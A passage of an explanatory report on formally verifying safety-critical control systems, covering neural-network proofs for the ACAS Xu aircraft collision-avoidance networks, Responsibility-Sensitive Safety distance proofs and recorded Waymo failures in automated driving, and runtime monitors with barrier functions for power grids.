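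The ACAS X team had already found this fault by simulation and was correcting it, so it isn't evidence that proofs find faults that simulation misses. The larger benefit was a systematic list of suspicious states, which the team could use as difficult test cases. The comparison assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and checked only the states stored in the table, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe it as a thorough test, not a verification of ACAS X.

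### How to verify a neural network

The table for ACAS Xu needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate it. The networks took up less than 3 MB, but nobody could check them entry by entry, as Jeannin and colleagues had checked the table, because a network accepts any input value in a continuous range.

Most units in these networks compute $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. This unit, called a ReLU, outputs zero if $z$ is negative and $z$ itself otherwise. A very small network with two such units might compute:

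$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2$$

Suppose the property to prove is $y \le 1$. The simplest method calculates a range for each unit's output, which is 0 to 2 for the first unit and 0 to 1 for the second. Subtracting the ranges gives $-1 \le y \le 2$, which is correct but too wide to prove the property because the calculation treats the two units as independent. For $y$ to equal 2, the first unit would have to output 2, which requires $x = 2$, and the second would have to output 0, which requires $x \le 1$.

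Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer:

- If $x \le 1$, the second unit outputs 0, so $y = x$, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If $x \ge 1$, the second unit outputs $x - 1$, so $y = x - (x-1) = 1$.

Together the cases prove that $0 \le y \le 1$. Only the second unit needed a split, since the first never receives a negative input. In general, each unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases, so $n$ units can require $2^n$ cases. For 300 units that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one.

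Newer tools avoid many splits by replacing each unit with straight-line bounds. Here, $\max(0, x-1)$ is never less than $x-1$, so $y \le x - (x-1) = 1$, which proves the property without splitting. The choice of line matters, because the equally valid bound $\max(0, x-1) \ge 0$ gives only $y \le 2$. The best current tools search for good lines and split into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

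### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first major attempt to verify the ACAS Xu networks, and it used an SMT solver built for ReLUs. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

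Reluplex splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repeated attempts to find consistent values for it have failed. It often needed to split only about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, which made the problem manageable, though some checks still took days.

| Property, in simplified form | Networks | Result | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower aircraft, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
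| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| With an aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

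Reluplex also proved four other properties, each on a single network.

The last refutation in the table showed that a network disagreed with the original ACAS Xu table, as simulations had also suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. In the 35 other cases, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable even though the specification ruled it out. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one when the other aircraft is already far away.

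Rounding errors could also have made the proofs wrong. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee a correct result.

### One decision and the closed loop

All of these properties concern one decision. They say which advisory a network gives in a certain situation, but not whether the aircraft then avoids a collision. A system could always turn when an aircraft is directly ahead and still turn too late, or turn left and then right until the two aircraft meet. Let $N(s)$ be the advice in state $s$, and $f$ the motion of both aircraft over the next second. The two kinds of property are:

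$$\text{One decision:}\quad s \in S \;\Rightarrow\; N(s) \in A$$

$$\text{Closed loop:}\quad s_{k+1} = f(s_k, N(s_k)) \;\text{ and }\; s_k \notin \text{Collision} \;\text{ for every } k$$

The first property holds if the advice is in an acceptable set $A$ whenever the state is in the set $S$. The second must hold from every permitted starting state. It is a closed-loop property because each piece of advice changes the state that the next one depends on.

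Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property for the same 45 networks. To make the task as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. Networks that could not avoid a collision under these conditions could hardly be safe in real flight.

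Their method rounds the positions, speeds and directions before the network runs. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the tool can simply run the network on each one without analysing its units. The search then works backwards:

1. Divide all collision states into small groups. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
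3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the states in which the advice really would have led towards the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves that group unreachable, or until the search reaches a permitted starting state, which reveals a collision.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Rounding might have caused the collision, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was slow and the first advice to turn came too late. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the networks' advice turned it back into that path.

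The system with rounding was proved safe when its own aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. But few unmanned aircraft fly as fast as 1,000 feet per second (nearly 1,100 km/h), and the original networks could cause a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

Simulation would have shown that the networks were unsafe, but not how widespread the problem was. When both aircraft flew at the same height, a batch of 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When their heights were converging, it took about 14 batches of that size to find a single collision. In 150 million simulations at the same height, no collision occurred with the aircraft guided by the networks flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

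These results show that correct advice in selected situations is poor evidence of safety over a whole encounter. The single-decision properties that Reluplex proved are still true. The results do not show that ACAS Xu as a whole is unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype and the analysis did not cover the original table.

### What the tools can verify in 2026

The clearest measure of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run neural network verifiers on the same problems, using rented hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

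Current tools quickly solve problems that took Reluplex days. The 2026 competition included 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | The controller is stable | 100% of 80 |
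| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice in given situations | 100% of 186 |
| Wear of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimates of remaining life respond sensibly to sensor data | 100% of 62 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels do not change the label | 80% of 200 |

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the properties checked on it allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer possibilities than changing every pixel. The competition's percentages also depend on how each problem set's proposers chose its cases. The team behind α,β-CROWN, one of the competing tools, proposed the CIFAR-100 set and removed the easiest cases. Another image set, on which the best tool settled 63.3 per cent, deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve. On the full collection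 behind that set, the verifier ran out of time on only about 5 per cent of 60,000 checks. These figures make verification of camera images look much more useful than it is, because a small change to each pixel is a poor model of fog or a dirty lens.

For flight control, the more encouraging results are on closed-loop problems. In one set of these problems, a single network combines a controller and a model of the machine's motion, along with a learned function that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show that no marked state breaks the safety rule and that the controller never leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. The marked states then form an invariant set, so a proof for one step guarantees safety for any number of steps from a marked state. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 cases, but half of the answers were counterexamples rather than proofs, and the systems had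 only two to six state variables.

The verification tools are a weak point. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition's main track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such error, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of it. Most of these tools do not produce a proof that a small separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks Lean proofs, so users have to trust the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

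### What aviation authorities accept

Authorities have so far judged collision avoidance systems mainly by their measured effect on risk. Developers simulate many encounters and compare how often near collisions occur with and without the system. Katz, Barrett and colleagues mention 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work. TCAS is a clear success by this measure. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft carries it. However, a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few new ones, as in the case of the aircraft turned back into danger.

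Learned components also fit badly into the usual rules for aircraft software. Under the main standard, DO-178C, developers of critical software trace the code to written requirements and test it until the tests have exercised all of its parts. Neither step serves its purpose for a neural network. A few tests can exercise all of the network's code, which is a short routine for multiplying and adding, but its behaviour depends on thousands of trained numbers that don't correspond to particular requirements. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs, but they still need a requirement to prove.

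In guidance on machine learning published in 2024, the European regulator, EASA, asks for evidence about the training data, performance on new data and stability under small changes to the input. A verifier can supply the evidence of stability for small networks. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, contributed the component-wear problems to VNN-COMP as a realistic case of this kind. In the competition report, the company describes checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. However, none of this evidence by itself establishes that a closed-loop system avoids collisions.

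*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) treats collision-avoidance networks as a test case for certification. It uses two open-source networks inspired by early ACAS X prototypes, one for horizontal and one for vertical advice. Both networks are proofs of concept, so they don't show what it costs to certify a network for this role.

Companies rarely publish certification costs, and no reliable total is available for ACAS X. The history of TCAS gives some idea of the effort. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, its rules interact in ways that are hard to predict, so even a small change requires extensive analysis before approval. Retraining a network could require even more analysis, because it may change the advice in every situation at once. Automatic proofs would help because engineers could rerun them on each new version.

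### Risk reduction, tractability and cost

For airliners, better proofs would probably prevent little additional harm. Mid-air collisions involving jet transport aircraft occur about once in 650 million flight hours, or roughly once every nine years at present traffic levels. Some of the remaining risk has causes other than faulty collision-avoidance advice, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, where TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. The benefit could be larger for unmanned aircraft, which have no pilot on board to watch for other aircraft, especially if their numbers grow quickly.

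Verifying properties of a small network's individual decisions is highly tractable. Verifying closed-loop safety is tractable under simple assumptions, but much harder with noisy sensors, slow reactions and another aircraft that turns unexpectedly. No system can guarantee an aircraft's safety from a faster one that is trying to hit it, so the specification has to limit what the other aircraft may do. Choosing those limits takes knowledge of real air traffic as well as mathematics.

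Computing time costs almost nothing by aviation standards. The ACAS Xu checks in VNN-COMP take at most six hours on one rented server, and Bak and Tran's successful proof took about half an hour on another. The main expenses are expert time and the approval process. Designers can reduce both by making the system easier to verify. Bak and Tran suggest keeping the rounding step in the finished product, so that the network behaves like a large table that a computer can check exhaustively. Rounding makes the system's advice slightly less precise, but it lets the same method work on any network with few inputs, whatever its size or design.

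## Automated driving

Cars routinely pass within a couple of metres of each other, so a safety rule for driving can't require a large distance between them, as the rule for aircraft does. Drivers also can't avoid every collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway. If those cars swerve into it, it can't prevent a crash, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay parked. The paper therefore proposes a narrower guarantee, that an automated car never causes a collision.

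Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an alternative to demonstrating safety by mileage. They estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and that society will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing that on the road would take around 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A proof about driving rules still applies after such a change, as long as the new software follows the rules.

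### The safe following distance

RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or take right of way that others haven't given. It must be careful where it can't see well, and it must avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. The first rule leads to a minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\;\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

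The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$. The response time $\rho$ is the time between the front car starting to brake and the rear car starting to brake. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ throughout this time, and the first two terms give the distance it covers. The third term is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, where $b_r$ is its weakest assumed braking. The last term is the front car's braking distance, where $b_f$ is its hardest assumed braking. This term reduces the required gap because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

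Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In metres:

$$d_{\min} = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 - 56.25 \approx 79$$

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| The response time is 0.3 seconds | 70 m |
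| The rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 19 m |
| The front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 135 m |
| Ice limits the rear car to 1 m/s², but the front car still has grip | 440 m |

The proof is valid in every row, so safety depends on the assumptions. The two-second rule that drivers learn gives 60 metres at this speed, so the gap the theorem requires can be much longer or much shorter than the one they are taught. A car that keeps a gap of 19 metres is safe only if it can brake at 8 m/s². If worn tyres halve its braking, it will hit the car in front while travelling about 47 km/h faster than that car. A gap of 79 metres is safer, but other drivers will keep moving into it.

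A car also cannot determine how hard the car in front can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, so that every driver, human or automated, can rely on the same assumptions.

### What the proof establishes

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond by braking at $b_r$ or more, after no longer than the response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved in KeYmaera X, the proof assistant used for ACAS X, that a car that does so never hits the one in front. The proof depends on this invariant, where $x_r$ and $x_f$ are the cars' positions:

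$$x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} \;\le\; x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The condition means that if both cars braked now, the rear one would stop behind the front one. With several cars nearby, the automated car calculates the acceleration limit each one imposes and obeys the strictest. The computation therefore grows with the number of cars, not with the number of possible combinations of their movements.

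Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distance is minimal, because at any shorter distance the worst case allowed by the assumptions ends in a collision. Engineers can therefore safely shorten it only by changing the assumptions, for example by fitting better brakes. The proof covers cars moving along a lane in the same or opposite directions, but Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways movement, which lane changes require, for later work.

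The assumptions also exclude some ordinary situations. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the vehicles stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. For example, if a lorry that brakes at no more than 4 m/s² is followed by a car that brakes at 8 m/s², both travelling at 30 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the car can stop in less space. But the lorry slows down first, so the car needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid touching it. The theorem is still true, because it assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula to cover such cases.

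Koopman and colleagues also list many reasons why a car's braking ability may be uncertain, including hot or wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope and a bend that uses up some of the tyres' grip. Assuming the worst about all of these would make the car drive too slowly for anyone to want it. They suggest dividing road conditions into narrow ranges, such as "dry and flat" or "icy hill", and proving the car safe within each one. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified the conditions it is in, which has to be settled by measurement.

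Each proof covers only one kind of driving situation. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) explains that crossings, merging lanes and oncoming traffic each need their own rule and proof, and that a complete set would take enormous effort. A partial set can still be useful in a runtime monitor that hands control to a simple backup controller when the car is about to break a rule. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) develops this arrangement further. However, in situations that no rule covers, the car depends entirely on its main driving software, which has no proof.

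The guarantee also covers only crashes the car would be to blame for, so the car could still be in many others if other drivers often break the assumptions. The fifth rule helps a little by requiring the car to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes where it safely can.

### Standards and formalised traffic law

Mobileye and its then parent company Intel used RSS in their test fleet, according to Koopman and colleagues. Hasuo describes a software library of RSS rules that works with simulators. Researchers now use the model widely in testing. *ScenePilot* (2026) treats RSS distances as deliberately conservative and derives a version closer to the physical limits, which helps testers find scenes where the car under test fails to prevent an avoidable crash. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to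 driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any connection delay would lengthen the response time, and in the example above, each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 5 metres to the safe distance.

Another way to assign blame, used in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is to replay a dangerous encounter with a reference driver in place of the car under test. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the car was probably at fault. The main reference driver is a model linked to a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. Because the verdict may depend on the choice of model, the paper adds two further checks, one of which is RSS.

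IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, is the closest thing to an agreed list of assumptions. According to IEEE, the engineering body behind it, the standard sets out the minimum that developers must assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of scenarios. A companion document from 2024, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, describes ways to choose values for these assumptions. Two companies could apparently follow the standard but use different braking limits, and therefore different safe distances. IEEE also warns that following the companion document doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system.

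Other researchers formalise the traffic laws that already exist. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes versions of German motorway rules in temporal logic, which CaMeLoT uses to check agents' plans. A rule about school buses might look like this:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{bus signals active} \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{passing the bus}\big)$$

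The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment". A computer can check a planned route against a formula that uses it. For rules about distances or speeds, the computer can also calculate by how much the route meets or breaks them.

*SanDRA* (2025) uses such formulas to check driving actions that a language model proposes. One of its rules comes from German law, which generally requires drivers to leave enough room to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The law doesn't specify how hard that braking could be, so the formula needs a maximum deceleration for the vehicle ahead, as RSS does.

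Traffic laws also conflict. A car may have to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry, and a planner that treats every rule as absolute would wait behind the lorry indefinitely. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses this by ranking the rules, so that the planner breaks a rule only to avoid breaking a more important one. Few traffic codes contain such a ranking, so someone still has to choose it.

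Language models could reduce the work of translating laws into a form that software can check. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) attempts this by using them to translate traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. But a mistranslated traffic law is as hard to notice as a mistranslated refund policy, and the consequences are worse.

### The perception gap

All these rules depend on facts such as "there is a car 79 metres ahead", which the automated car infers from camera, radar and laser data, largely with neural networks. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the perception system misses the car in front, nothing guarantees that the automated car will avoid hitting it.

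Proving that a network detects pedestrians correctly would require a formula that is true of every image containing a pedestrian and false of all others. For a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the formula would have to cover 1.8 million numbers. It would have to include a child in a costume and a man half hidden by a van, but exclude a woman on a poster. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, so developers use labelled images, which give the right answer only for those images. Proving that small changes to the pixels leave the network's answer unchanged doesn't help if the original answer was wrong.

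Modelling the surroundings is nearly as hard. As with aircraft, the environment model has to assume limits on what other road users will do. Engineers must justify those limits with measurements, or find assumptions the car can check as it drives. Some relevant facts, such as ice under the tyres, may not show up in the sensor data at all.

One partial answer is to specify what the whole car must do, then work out how accurate its perception has to be. Suppose the measured gap is wrong by at most 0.5 metres and the front car's measured speed by at most 1 m/s. In the worst case, the front car is half a metre closer than measured and travels at 29 m/s instead of 30. The original proof still applies if the automated car keeps a measured gap of about 83 metres instead of 79.

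An error bound of this kind covers small errors in a detected car's estimated position, but not a car that the system fails to detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. If each system misses an object about once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both miss it about once in a billion hours. But fog or low sun can affect several sensors at once. If 1 per cent of one system's misses coincide with misses by the other, both miss an object about once in 3 million hours, more than 300 times as often.

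Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are another partial solution. Hasuo mentions that such a monitor could look for low confidence in the network's output or disagreement between sensors. Neither sign is certain, since a network can be confidently wrong. False alarms are also a problem, because a monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000 would interrupt the car about every 17 minutes. No one can prove that the monitor catches every unfamiliar scene, because "unfamiliar" is as hard to define as "pedestrian".

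Recent work has improved how engineers measure perception more than what they can prove about it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* proposes measuring whether a system detects every object that matters for safety, taking weather into account because snow lengthens braking distances. This is more useful than average accuracy, which gives equal weight to missing a car on the horizon and missing one 20 metres ahead.

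### Recorded failures of driverless cars

If most failures come from planning, formal driving rules could prevent many of them. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found in a mathematical model that planning failures affected safety far more than perception failures, largely because the model assumed that perception rarely fails. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes simulated crashes that involved both kinds of failure. The planning and control software of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, made the car weave until it left its lane. The car then hit walls and poles that its perception system had not reliably detected.

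There is no reliable count of real failures by cause. The best substitute is a few recent recalls, investigations and news reports, all about Waymo, which runs thousands of driverless taxis in the United States.

| Failure | What happened | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | The car slowed down but drove into the water | Planning |
| Power failure, December 2025 | Cars froze and blocked traffic | Planning |
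| Motorway roadworks, 2026 | Cars drove past closure signs | Planning, perception or both |
| School buses, from 2025 | Cars passed buses that had stopped for children | Remote operation in one case; not established for most |
| Child struck, January 2026 | The car braked but still hit her | Prediction of a hidden pedestrian, or speed |

The flood is the clearest planning failure. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that the software detected the hazard and slowed the car but still let it continue. The car was empty and nobody was hurt. A formal rule against entering standing water on fast roads could have prevented this, because the software had already detected the hazard. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that failed traffic lights confused the cars during the power failure in San Francisco. A rule that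 only prohibits collisions would not have helped there, because a stationary car satisfies it.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars drove past ramp closure signs. The recall notice attributes this to wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the roadworks, or both. A formal rule would help only with wrong priorities.

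The school bus violations have been the most persistent. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) counts 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but a year later the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after the update. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says it handles thousands of school bus encounters a week, more safely than human drivers. None of the incidents in Austin involved a collision.

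Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one of them, in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus in January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. A car proven to satisfy the school bus formula above could have done the same, because it would have relied on the same wrong answer. A safer rule would keep the car waiting until both its own sensors and the assistant reported that the signals were off. Engineers could prove that the car follows this rule, although the car would sometimes wait longer than necessary.

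The child in Santa Monica got out of a car in a queue and crossed in front of it, according to investigators' preliminary findings reported in Land Line. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at about 16 mph would have stopped just in time. These figures are approximate, but they show that a small difference in the speed a rule permits when visibility is limited can determine whether the car hits someone. A cautious rule would have to assume that a child might step out from any queue of cars near a school.

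Two of these cases were planning failures, one may have involved planning or perception, and the deciding factor in another was a hidden pedestrian. The causes of the bus violations are mostly unknown. None of these incidents was a failure to keep a safe following distance, the part of RSS with the strongest proof. The sample is small and comes from one company, and cases reach investigators and the press partly because they are unusual. Still, it suggests that rules about hazards the car has already detected would prevent more of the current failures than further proofs about braking.

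### Risk reduction, tractability and cost

Proofs about driving can probably reduce risk moderately. The potential benefit is large because Waymo alone provides over half a million trips a week, and one software fault can affect every car in a fleet. But a proof about planning can't prevent a crash that happens because the car fails to detect a pedestrian or a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer.

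Verifying that a car keeps a safe following distance is highly tractable, and verifying rules for responding to detected hazards should be too if people can agree on the wording. A complete set of driving rules is much harder because there are so many situations and the rules differ between countries. Correct perception is not tractable as a formal property. Engineers can prove that a car is safe if its perception errors stay within certain limits, but they need road data to show that the errors stay within those limits.

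Checking a formula such as the safe distance takes very little computing power, even many times a second. Most of the expense is in writing the rules and measuring how well the car perceives its surroundings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that validating the sensors would take around 100,000 hours of driving data. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day could collect that in ten days, but establishing what was on the road at each moment would take much longer. Hasuo expects proved rules to remain useful for decades. The theorems will, but the assumed values will need revision as brakes, tyres and traffic change. Overcautious values make a car leave long gaps and brake often, so the ride is slower and less comfortable, and the operator will want to relax the values. Regulators could limit that pressure by requiring companies to publish the values they use and to report each time a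 road user exceeds them.

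## Power grids and other physical plant

Controllers of power grids and industrial plant mostly avoid the perception problem that limits proofs about cars, because sensors can measure a temperature or a voltage directly. The equipment also has written limits, such as a power line's maximum operating temperature. The dynamics are difficult to verify because a grid has thousands of connected parts and a fault in one can affect the others within seconds.

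Today's grid automation follows fixed rules, such as activating backup power when the voltage drops, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. Learned controllers could coordinate huge numbers of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, but the University of Oxford says the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting them.

### A main controller, a monitor and a backup

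Engineers call the combination of an unverified main controller, a runtime monitor and a proved backup controller the Simplex architecture. It depends on the idea of a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. In each control period, the monitor takes the current state $x$ and the main controller's proposed action $u$, and approves the action only if:

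$$\text{path}(x,u) \cap \text{Unsafe} = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad \text{next}(x,u) \in \text{Recoverable}$$

The plant must stay safe throughout the period and be in a recoverable state at the end. Otherwise, the backup controller acts instead.

The invariant is that the plant is always in a recoverable state. An approved action moves the plant from one recoverable state to another, and if the monitor rejects an action, the backup controller keeps the plant recoverable by definition. Because this holds however the main controller chooses its actions, engineers need proofs only for the backup controller and the switch to it, and they can retrain the main controller without redoing those proofs.

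The rule for handing control back to the main controller needs no safety proof either, because the monitor keeps checking. A poor rule would make the plant switch between controllers too often, but would not make it unsafe.

### A barrier function for a power line

To use this arrangement, engineers need a way to tell which states are recoverable. A barrier function $h$ gives each state a number that is negative if the state is unsafe and zero or more if it is safe. It must also satisfy a condition on how fast it can fall, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant:

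$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

As $h$ gets closer to zero, it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it can't fall at all.

Suppose a power line must stay below 90 °C. Its temperature $T$ depends on the load $P$ in megawatts, with time in minutes:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -0.1(T-20) + 0.1P$$

The first term is cooling towards the surrounding air at 20 °C, and the second is heating by the load. (In a real line, heating grows with the square of the current.) The natural barrier function is the remaining margin, $h = 90 - T$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the condition becomes $dT/dt \le 0.5(90-T)$, and substituting the model gives a limit on the load:

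$$P \le 430 - 4T$$

| Line temperature | Highest permitted load |
|---|---|
| 60 °C | 190 MW |
| 80 °C | 110 MW |
| 85 °C | 90 MW |
| 90 °C | 70 MW |

A fixed limit of 70 MW would also be safe, since the temperature of a line carrying a constant 70 MW approaches 90 °C but never exceeds it. The barrier function is useful because it allows a cooler line to carry much more temporarily.

The line never reaches 90 °C if it starts below that temperature, because the condition implies:

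$$h(t) \ge h(0)\, e^{-0.5t}$$

The margin is 10 degrees at 80 °C. At least 0.8 degrees remain after five minutes, and the margin keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. This holds for every sequence of loads within the limit, so the main controller can choose any of them.

Suppose the wind drops and the true cooling rate is 0.08 instead of 0.1. At 90 °C, a load of 70 MW then heats the line by 1.4 degrees per minute. A line that starts at 80 °C and always carries the highest permitted load passes 90 °C after about three minutes and settles near 93 °C. The theorem is still true, but only for a line that cools faster than the real one. Engineers could instead use the lowest plausible cooling rate, which would reduce the limit to 98 MW at 80 °C and 56 MW at 90 °C. In this example, allowing for a 20 per cent error in the cooling rate reduces the line's capacity at 90 °C by 20 per cent.

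The limit also has to change continuously with the temperature. If the monitor checked only every five minutes, it might approve 110 MW at 80 °C, and the line would be at nearly 100 °C by the next check. The monitor therefore has to predict the margin at the end of each period. At 110 MW the line initially warms by 5 degrees per minute, so a simple prediction of the margin after five minutes is $10 - 5 \times 5 = -15$, and the monitor rejects the load. The true margin would be about $-10$, because warming slows as the line gets hotter. In general, the monitor also has to subtract an upper bound on the prediction's error.

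A Lyapunov function proves a different property, stability, meaning that the plant returns to its normal state after a disturbance. The function is zero in the normal state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases over time whenever the plant is outside that state. For example, the line settles at 70 °C under a steady load of 50 MW. The function $V = (T-70)^2$ proves this because $dV/dt = -0.2V$. A grid needs both kinds of proof because its generators must return to a common frequency after a fault without overloading any lines.

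### A test on a simulated microgrid

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied this method to a small grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The main controller was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 units, and the backup was a droop controller, a simple type that power engineers have long used. The solar equipment's output voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts.

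The network brought the voltage to its target in about 30 per cent less time than the backup controller. To test the monitor, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched to the backup about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. An overcautious monitor would have switched much earlier and lost most of the network's speed advantage.

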